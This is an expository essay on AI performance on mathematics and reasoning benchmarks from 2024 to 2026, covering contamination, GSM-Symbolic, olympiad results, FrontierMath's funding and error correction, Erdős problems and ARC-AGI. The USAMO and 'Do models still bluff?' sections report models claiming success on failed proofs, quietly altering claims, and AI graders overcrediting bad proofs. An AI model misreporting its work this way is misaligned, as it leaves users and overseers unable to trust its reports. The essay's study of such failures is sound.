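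Mathematics contests have new problems every year, so researchers don't have to write a fresh test themselves. *MathArena* (2025) runs models on contests soon after the organisers release the problems. Across seven contests and 162 problems, the best models outperformed the top 1 percent of human participants. A model may have practised on similar problems, as the students have, but it can't have memorised the answers to a contest held after its training.

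### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

A model might memorise the pattern of a solution instead of the answer, and apply that pattern to any question that looks similar. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, tested for this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same logic.

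Small models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87 percent to 79, while GPT-4o only went from 95.0 to 94.9. Scores also varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that one wouldn't expect such variation from a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics.

That seems wrong, at least for a child who makes mistakes. If a pupil gets 79 percent of sums right, with luck deciding which ones, and takes fifty tests of 100 questions each, the best and worst results will typically be about 18 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues also concede that the drops from the original questions to the new versions are not significant under the statistical assumptions of one group of critics.

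The other experiment in "GSM-Symbolic", which is harder to dismiss, added to each question a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1 percent, o1-mini's to 66.0 and o1-preview's to 77.4. Giving models eight worked versions of the same question, without the extra clause, generally didn't restore their scores.

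The kiwi mistake is understandable, because every number in a school exercise usually matters, and someone used to such exercises might assume that the small fruit shouldn't count. o1-preview's answer to another question is harder to excuse. The question asks what Liam must pay *now* for school supplies, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year, and the model calculated the total using last year's prices.

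Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as support for the view that language models match patterns and don't reason formally. When they made questions harder by adding two relevant clauses, Gemma2-9B's score dropped to 42 percent, but o1-preview still got 94 percent. When the added clauses were irrelevant, o1-preview made about two-fifths fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. The newest model they tested was therefore the least affected, though it still had the weakness. They tested no later models, so their experiment can't show whether the weakness later disappeared.

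### Right answers without proofs

Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards a right answer however the model reached it, so a model could do very well on MATH and the AIME while reasoning badly. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that many did. They tested eleven models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so contamination was not an issue for those models, and added others over the following weeks. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges marked the proofs for each problem, from a group of four who had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

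Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less out of 42, including OpenAI's o3-mini, with 0.9. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven models wrote earned full marks. The highest average was 12.6, for a May update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3.

The models almost always claimed success, despite their low scores. The judges noted only two exceptions, both attempts in which OpenAI's o3 said it had no rigorous solution. Models called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always holds. These false claims are more worrying than the low scores, because most people can't solve these problems either, but they generally know when they have failed.

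Petrov and colleagues traced some of this to training. One problem was to find all whole numbers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, then wrote only 2 in its answer box, apparently treating the box as a place for a single number. Petrov and colleagues concluded that models were "still far from" rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, and that the training methods of the time might not be enough to reach it.

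The results also gave a reason to expect quick progress. The original DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0 points, and the version updated in May averaged 12.6. The update came out after the problems were public, so exposure to them in training might have raised its score. Even so, a sixfold gain in a few months should have made people cautious about how long the finding would last.

### The olympiads of 2024 to 2026

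The IMO has the same format as the USAMO, with two sessions of four and a half hours, but its contestants come from around the world. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that AlphaProof was a specialised system that wrote proofs in a formal language. It also needed two or three days of computing.

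In July 2025, four months after the USAMO result, Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal result. The olympiad's graders confirmed Google's score, and VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* describes this as the first official gold-level grading of an AI system. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said its model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access.

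Models failed at proofs in the spring and won gold in the summer mainly because they were different models. The two winners were experimental, and nobody outside the companies could use them. When the MathArena project gave the same six problems to publicly available models, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31 percent. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) quotes MathArena's verdict, "Not Even Bronze". What Petrov and colleagues had found was therefore still true of the models people could use, but it gave little indication of what the companies had in development or how soon the public would get it.

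Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any a system had solved. On this view, models with a wide range of abilities would probably have scored 35 points, so the score couldn't be used to distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one.

The 2026 olympiad in Shanghai removed most of the doubt. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants had full marks. RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, said it had received the problems after the contestants finished, allowed no human intervention and sent the solutions to the organisers for grading.

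This time publicly available models did just as well. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the six problems, which were published after the models' training ended. Proofs with a gap in any essential step received no credit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, also solved all six, in versions written for a proof-checking program. With the same method, they got full marks at the physics and informatics olympiads and about 97 out of 100 in chemistry.

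After those last results, the narrowness objection, that winning requires a machine made for the purpose, no longer applies, though all of these are still school contests. AlphaProof was built for formal mathematics and could do nothing else. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher who said in 2025 that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Outsiders couldn't check this because the model was unreleased, but a year later they could see ordinary commercial models winning.

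The harness, meaning the software around a model, still made a large difference to weaker models. In the AutoFyn tests, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points with its maker's own software and 32.0 with AutoFyn's, which was above the gold cutoff of 29. But the weaker models didn't solve Problem 3 with any harness, failing it in all 18 of their runs.

### Do models still bluff?

By 2026 the best models could write olympiad proofs, but Petrov and colleagues had also complained that models claimed success when they had failed. Several members of the same team returned to this problem in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026), which describes a test that asks models to prove claims that recent research papers have shown to be false. A model gets no marks for a supposed proof, a third of the marks for quietly changing the claim into something provable, two-thirds for admitting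 that it can't prove the claim, and full marks for saying that the claim is false.

When the team introduced the test in March 2026, models regularly "proved" the false claims. On a harder version from August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never did so. It identified the claim as false 77 times and said it couldn't find a proof the other 91 times. This almost completely reverses the 2025 finding. It is also weak evidence against the concern raised by the kiwi problem, since a model that forced every question into a familiar pattern would presumably have produced some proofs here.

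Other models have not caught up. A model that always answered "I can't prove this" would score 67 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40 and 54 percent on the three latest editions, so it must sometimes have presented false proofs or changed the claim without saying so. No openly available model scored above 67 percent either.

Models have also had trouble recognising bad proofs. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 mark models' USAMO solutions, and the two graders gave some models about twenty times the points that human judges had. The problem was smaller in 2026 but persisted. NVIDIA entered a system in that year's IMO, and the olympiad's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), two of its six proofs earned only one point each, though both the system's own checker and a separate panel of models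 had credited them.

### How people received the medal

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the website AISafety.info, gives an AI winning a gold medal at the IMO as a typical example of a fire alarm, but only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning could be expected soon afterwards. A footnote written after AlphaProof fell one point short of gold in 2024 says that no such agreement existed and that one more point would not create it.

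When Google's and OpenAI's models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some reporters treated it as a step toward general AI. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, called it a breakthrough in the race to build systems that "can rival human intelligence", and quoted an expert who thought AI was less than a year from helping to crack unsolved problems. Others reported a human victory because five teenagers had perfect scores and neither AI did. Popular Science ran the headline *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, and The Sun (Malaysia) ran *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold-level scores*. Those headlines were accurate about the five, but Dawn noted that only about 10 percent of the contestants, who were already among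 the best in their countries, won gold.

Mathematicians' opinions were more divided than Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* suggests. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, called Google's solutions "astonishing in many respects", but said the organisers could not verify how much computing the models had used, whether people had helped them or whether the results were reproducible. Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, warned that what an AI can do depends heavily on how it is tested. A human contestant would also score higher if allowed to make many attempts and submit the best one.

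Tao's point also holds for 2026. NVIDIA's system generated about 707 million tokens (pieces of words), the length of several thousand books, to find its six proofs. It found the four good ones within 76 minutes, so a contestant could have objected to the number of attempts but not to the time. The number of attempts matters less for judging whether AI can prove such things at all than for judging whether a contest is fair.

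Most sceptics objected instead that olympiad problems are not research. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found the gold medal "immensely impressive" but pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in its announcement of the result, reprinted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. It estimated that top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, one minute for MATH, ten for the AIME and a hundred for the IMO.

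A working year is about 120,000 minutes, so a year of research is three tenfold steps beyond the IMO, the same distance as from school sums to the IMO. Litt's observation about the size of that gap is compatible with OpenAI's observation about how fast models were closing it. Litt named the likely obstacles, such as long-term planning and a shortage of training data, and allowed that some or all of them might be solved soon.

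In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued that the skills an olympiad tests are far from the most important ones in research, since many top scorers become competent but not stellar mathematicians. That is a reasonable point about people, but he also called a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy". The careers of contest winners don't justify that much confidence, because a model's strengths need not go together the way a person's do. Models began solving open research problems not long afterwards.

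The best AI score at the IMO rose by one problem a year, from 28 to 35 to a perfect 42 in 2026, so headlines could no longer say that teenagers had outscored AI. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) announced that AI had "caught up with people", and cited an investor who had given the problems to four leading systems and reported 42 points for each. GMA Network covered the story mainly as news about two Chinese companies. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired all their contest tests, from the AIME to the USAMO, and now use problems from new research papers.

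## Can the objections explain success on research mathematics?

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, launched in November 2024, so that nobody could dismiss a high score the way people had dismissed scores on MMLU and the school contests. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for the test and kept unpublished, so that models could not find copies on the web. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Every answer is a definite object that a program can check, such as a matrix or a very large whole number. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts, because someone who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1 percent chance of guessing right.

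According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the problems in the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 consists of 50 research-level problems that Epoch AI added in 2025.

Six leading models took the test at launch, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They could write and run code and had ample time to think, but none solved more than 2 percent of the problems. Two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the hardest problems. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. Terence Tao thought that "in the near term" basically the only way to solve them without an expert in the area was for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with an AI and algebra software.

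### OpenAI's access to the answers

A month later, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent. Epoch AI's own tests of OpenAI's reasoning models produced much lower scores. For o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, OpenAI reported 32 percent and Epoch AI measured 11 percent. Epoch AI suggests in a note on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, or that the problems may have differed, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI used 290. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, read the reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run and found that it was extremely long and that the model caught many of its own mistakes. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance out of the model.

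OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to all the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not mention who could see the answers. The agreement did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

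OpenAI, one of the companies Epoch AI was testing, already had most of the answers to a test meant to rule out leaks. Epoch AI later checked whether this had helped by comparing how OpenAI's models did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions it didn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the result for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the result for the later GPT-5.4 Pro.

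| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If the models had memorised OpenAI's solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the first column than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 they did much worse, perhaps because the held-out problems happened to be easier. On Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better, which could be chance. Even if leaked solutions explained the whole difference, the model would still have scored 42 percent on Tiers 1–3 instead of 50.

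The comparison for Tiers 1–3 has a weakness, because OpenAI had all the problem statements and could have practised on them without the solutions. Results for later models also cannot show whether access helped o3 in 2024.

### Right answers by unintended routes

As on the AIME, a right answer didn't show that a model had reasoned as intended. Models solved two problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone using valid numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. On one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work. Another mathematician thought models kept failing on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. But after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

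The construct validity objection was strongest in early 2025. After hearing that o3 had scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, Glazer had expected it to win olympiad gold easily. But a few months later o3-mini, which by OpenAI's count could solve a third of FrontierMath, failed almost completely at the USAMO's proofs. The version OpenAI tested reasoned for longer and might have done better.

### The 2026 correction

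FrontierMath had a bigger flaw, which made models look worse than they were. At launch, Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the collection. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a final figure of 42 percent in June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this left 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

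The old scores could be misleading because 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and got no credit for the others would have scored only 57 percent. If GPT-5.4 Pro got no credit for faulty problems, its score of 50 percent would mean it solved about 87 percent of the sound ones. That is probably too high, since models sometimes get credit on faulty problems, as they did on MMLU, but the true figure must have been well above 50 percent.

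Models may have been near this limit for some time. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI estimated in an October 2025 article, listed on the organization's *AI in math* page, that less than 70 percent of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of that time. Between them, those models had already solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. Much of the rest was impossible for anybody to solve, although it was natural to think it was just too hard for the models.

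All models scored higher on the corrected set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75 percent on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 allows a rough comparison between the old and new sets. It can't have scored much above 19 percent on the old Tier 4, because that was the record until GPT-5.2 Pro beat it, but it scored 32 percent on the new one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

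The models' ranking stayed much the same, so the old test was good enough for comparing them, but it was a poor guide to how close they were to a perfect score. Faulty questions lowered MMLU scores by a few points at most, but they may have lowered FrontierMath scores by more than thirty.

OpenAI's exclusive access also looks less important because Anthropic's Fable 5 did better without it. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, and by late November the best score on Epoch AI's site was 100 percent. Two years earlier, no model had scored above 2 percent on the original problems, which were easier.

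### Problems without a known answer

Mathematicians can also prevent leaks by testing models on results they have proved but not yet published. A project called First Proof collects such problems from its contributors' research and asks for full proofs. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. The C– undersells that result, since the problems came from professional mathematicians' research.

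An open problem has no answer to leak, provided it really is open. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. When the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the problems listed as open, it pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more. AI went on to help move about a hundred problems into the site's "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature in this way. The contamination objection was right about the problems whose solutions were already in the literature, even though the website had listed them as unsolved in good faith.

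The objection that models reproduce existing solutions became much harder to sustain in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Many mathematicians had worked on the problem and published partial results, so they would almost certainly have noticed an existing full solution. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed, and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

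A published solution shows that AI can solve a research problem, but not how often it succeeds. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Tao raised the same concern in a lecture that summer. He said that companies announce successes and not failures, and that outsiders usually can't tell what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians guided the model or how much of the solution was already in print.

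### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to provide the missing controls in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, because its problems ranged from famous ones to obscure ones that nobody had tried very hard to solve. For the new test, he looked for the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, and chose 68. Each had to be hard and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

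A model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checking software also checks that the model has proved the exact statement it was given, without assuming the conclusion or redefining a term to make the problem easier. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

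Five models took the test. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra make more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three others. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra had between two and five attempts on most of the problems it never solved, 172 in total.

One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* different whole numbers in which no two groups add up to the same total, and the question is how small the largest number can be. Powers of two always work, so a set of four could be 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the largest number is only 7 in the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, which also works. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to 0.22. Astra proved that it can be made as small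 as one likes if *n* is large enough, so the conjecture is false. The proof cost $405, so it didn't count toward the official score.

Astra can't have memorised the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), none of the tested models had training data from later than June 2026, and nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems by August. The proofs don't look memorised either. Astra proved one conjecture in all four attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think it used three different arguments across them.

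A model can still take techniques from its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from copying a published solution to combining known results in a new way. Much good mathematics written by people combines known results in this way, and if that counted as contamination, the term would apply to anyone who has read the literature.

By October 29, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems. This isn't comparable to Astra's 3 percent, because it counts solutions by anyone at any cost. Many of them came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs at once in October. That month its models also proved two conjectures that were central to their fields. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class. The local smoothing conjecture,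 from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed the same month. Generations of mathematicians had looked for a proof of that hypothesis, and it is very hard to believe that one was already in a model's training data, unnoticed.

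### The objections that are left

Critics can still say that a solved problem was easier than it had looked. Adamczewski and Bloom themselves warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. People could say the same of almost any success after the fact, as they did about chess and Go. The objection is harder to make about the problems on Bloom's list, because he chose them before anyone knew which of them a machine would solve.

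The cost of computing is a weaker objection. The official run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem. The additional attempts raise the average to about $44,000 for each of the five problems, which is probably still less than a mathematician's salary for the time such a problem might take. The low scores may also understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But the budget matters for judging what an ordinary user can get from a model, as it did with o3-mini.

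Mathematics is also only one field, and Erdős's problems cover only part of it. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Bloom's. Epoch AI's ability indexes suggest that models are somewhat uneven across fields. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set the record for mathematics with 170 points, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. That three-point gap is small, equal to about two months of progress on the general index. GPT-5.2 was the second-best model on that index when it came out in December 2025, with 155 points, and the best score had reached 173 by late November 2026.

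Software, however, is like mathematics in that a program can often check the result, which reinforcement learning on final answers requires. No program can check a legal strategy or a decision about which drug to develop this way, because the outcome may take years and depend on many other things. I expect progress in such work to be slower, but neither that expectation nor its opposite follows from the results in mathematics.

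All of these tests also give the model its questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for the problems he posed as for the theorems he proved, and that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite Daniel Litt, who finds that identifying the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. A model that proves a long-standing conjecture must have found some such statements on its own, so the two abilities overlap. But people had already chosen the conjecture as worth proving.

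## Why did three versions of ARC-AGI fall without settling the question?

Someone can do well on FrontierMath after years of study and still be slow to learn anything else. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought most AI benchmarks missed this difference because they measured skill. Developers can give a machine almost any amount of skill at one task with enough training data or hand-written rules. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he published a set of puzzles for this purpose, now called ARC-AGI-1.

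Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. His formula takes account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the task departs from anything it practised (the generalisation difficulty). Leaving out some weights, a system earns credit for each task it masters in proportion to

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

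Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, but one needed a hundred rounds of practice and the other a million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, but someone who saw only their final scores could not tell.

Comparing people with machines is then fair only if both start with about the same relevant knowledge. Chollet therefore limited the puzzles to ideas small children grasp, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects hold together. The puzzles contain no words and require no other knowledge of the world.

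### One grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

One of the public puzzles pairs a small grid, three squares by three, with a large one, nine by nine. Some squares in the small grid are coloured and the rest are black. The large grid can be divided into nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid. If a square is coloured, the matching block contains a copy of the whole small grid, and if it is black, the block is black. For example, if only the top-left and middle squares of the small grid are coloured, the large grid has copies in its top-left and middle blocks, with four coloured squares in all.

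The solver must choose the size of the answer grid and get every square right, so guessing has almost no chance of working. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one helps very little with the next. Chollet also kept some puzzles secret. He had therefore prepared for the contamination and narrowness objections before anyone raised them.

He wrote that the test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", and that a machine that matched people on it should be able to learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. But he also called the test a work in progress and listed its weaknesses. One was that nobody had yet established its validity, so a high score might not predict ability at anything else.

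### The slow years, and o3

OpenAI's models doubled their MMLU scores from 44 percent to 88, but their scores on Chollet's puzzles hardly rose. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that they went from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. Systems built specially for the puzzles did better. ARC Prize, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run a contest on the test, announced a record of 39 percent in June 2024. By Chollet's definition, language models seemed to have gained a lot of skill and very little intelligence.

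OpenAI's o3, which also raised the record on FrontierMath, came next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported on 20 December that o3 scored 75.7 percent within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The puzzles came from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize never published but companies' models see during testing. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

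The higher score was very expensive. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 for the higher-scoring setting gives more than a million dollars for the set, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle, and later estimates were higher still. Cost was a reasonable objection for Chollet, who cared about efficiency, but it soon stopped applying. A year later GPT-5.2 did about as well for around $12 a puzzle, largely because it no longer made huge numbers of attempts in parallel.

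OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Chollet had published them for that purpose, and the hidden puzzles have different rules, so o3 can't simply have memorised the answers. But practice counts as experience in Chollet's formula, so a system that needs it deserves less credit than one that doesn't. ARC Prize had not tested an o3 without this training, so nobody could tell how much it contributed to the score. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored only about 53 percent at its medium setting.

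Chollet did not think o3 was general AI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, early results from the next version of the test led him to think o3 might score below 30 percent on it even with the large budget, while a smart person would still score over 95 percent without training.

In the same ARC Prize post, he said people would know that general AI had arrived when it became "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that test, no score on a fixed set of puzzles can prove that general AI has arrived. Even if a machine solves them all, people still have to look for other tasks that are easy for them and hard for the machine, and general AI has arrived only when they can't find any.

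### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. On its website, ARC Prize said it had the same format as the first but was "resistant to brute force", under the motto "Scale is not enough". A program that blindly tried combinations of simple steps, such as rotating a shape or filling an outline, could solve many of the original puzzles. The new ones usually combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. For example, a puzzle might contain a key showing which colour to give a shape based on how many holes it has.

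The foundation tried the new puzzles on more than 400 people and kept the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. This is why people are said to score 100 percent. The average participant scored about 60 percent, so the 100 percent figure describes the group as a whole, much as MMLU's expert estimate did not describe any single expert.

ARC Prize estimated from partial tests that the cheaper setting of o3, which had scored 75.7 percent on the first version, would score about 4 percent on the second. This was good evidence for the narrowness objection. The puzzles looked the same and required no new knowledge, yet nearly all of the model's success disappeared when the rules became more complicated.

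Scores had recovered only partly by the end of 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning system in that year's contest, which 1,455 teams entered, scored 24 percent. Contest systems run without internet access and on about 20 cents' worth of computing per puzzle. Commercial models ran on larger budgets. Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* lists the best verified score for one in December 2025 as 37.6 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

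Chollet and colleagues considered the main advance of that year to be what they called refinement loops. In these loops, a system proposes a rule, often as a short program, runs it on the example grids, finds where the result is wrong, and tries again. This works because the examples include the answers, so a program can check a guess without a person's help. Reasoning models trained on math problems with checkable answers had the same advantage.

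When the third version came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two as effectively saturated. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* kept rising slightly afterward. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored exactly 98.5 percent between June and November. That score is probably the ceiling, and the last puzzle or two may have disputable answers.

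There were signs of contamination. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits without saying which colour each digit represents. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) reported that a model had still used the right colours in its reasoning, which suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles. These need not have included the hidden puzzles, because the public ones use the same colours.

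Practice is a bigger problem for this test than for MMLU. The 2025 contest winners trained their systems on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, while a person needs none. Chollet's formula would include this practice in the denominator, but the published score leaves it out. Two systems with the same score on ARC-AGI-2 could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

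The third version replaces puzzles with 135 games. ARC Prize describes them as video-game-like, with a hidden set that models can't memorise. The games have no instructions. A player sees a grid, has a few controls, and must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels add new mechanics, so players have to build on what they learned in earlier ones.

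Before the launch, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model earns full marks for a level if it needs no more actions than the baseline, and fewer marks the more it needs. This score is closer to Chollet's definition than earlier ones were, because every action adds to the model's experience with the game.

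The scoring rule ARC Prize published at launch penalizes wasted actions steeply because it squares a model's efficiency. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets (10 ÷ 20)², or 25 percent, of the marks for the level, and a model that takes 100 gets 1 percent. A model can therefore finish some levels by inefficient trial and error and still score below 1 percent in total.

ARC Prize launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%". The two numbers are hard to compare because the first means that people had solved every game, while the second is an efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the same scale. By that estimate, the gap was still huge but about half as wide as the slogan suggested.

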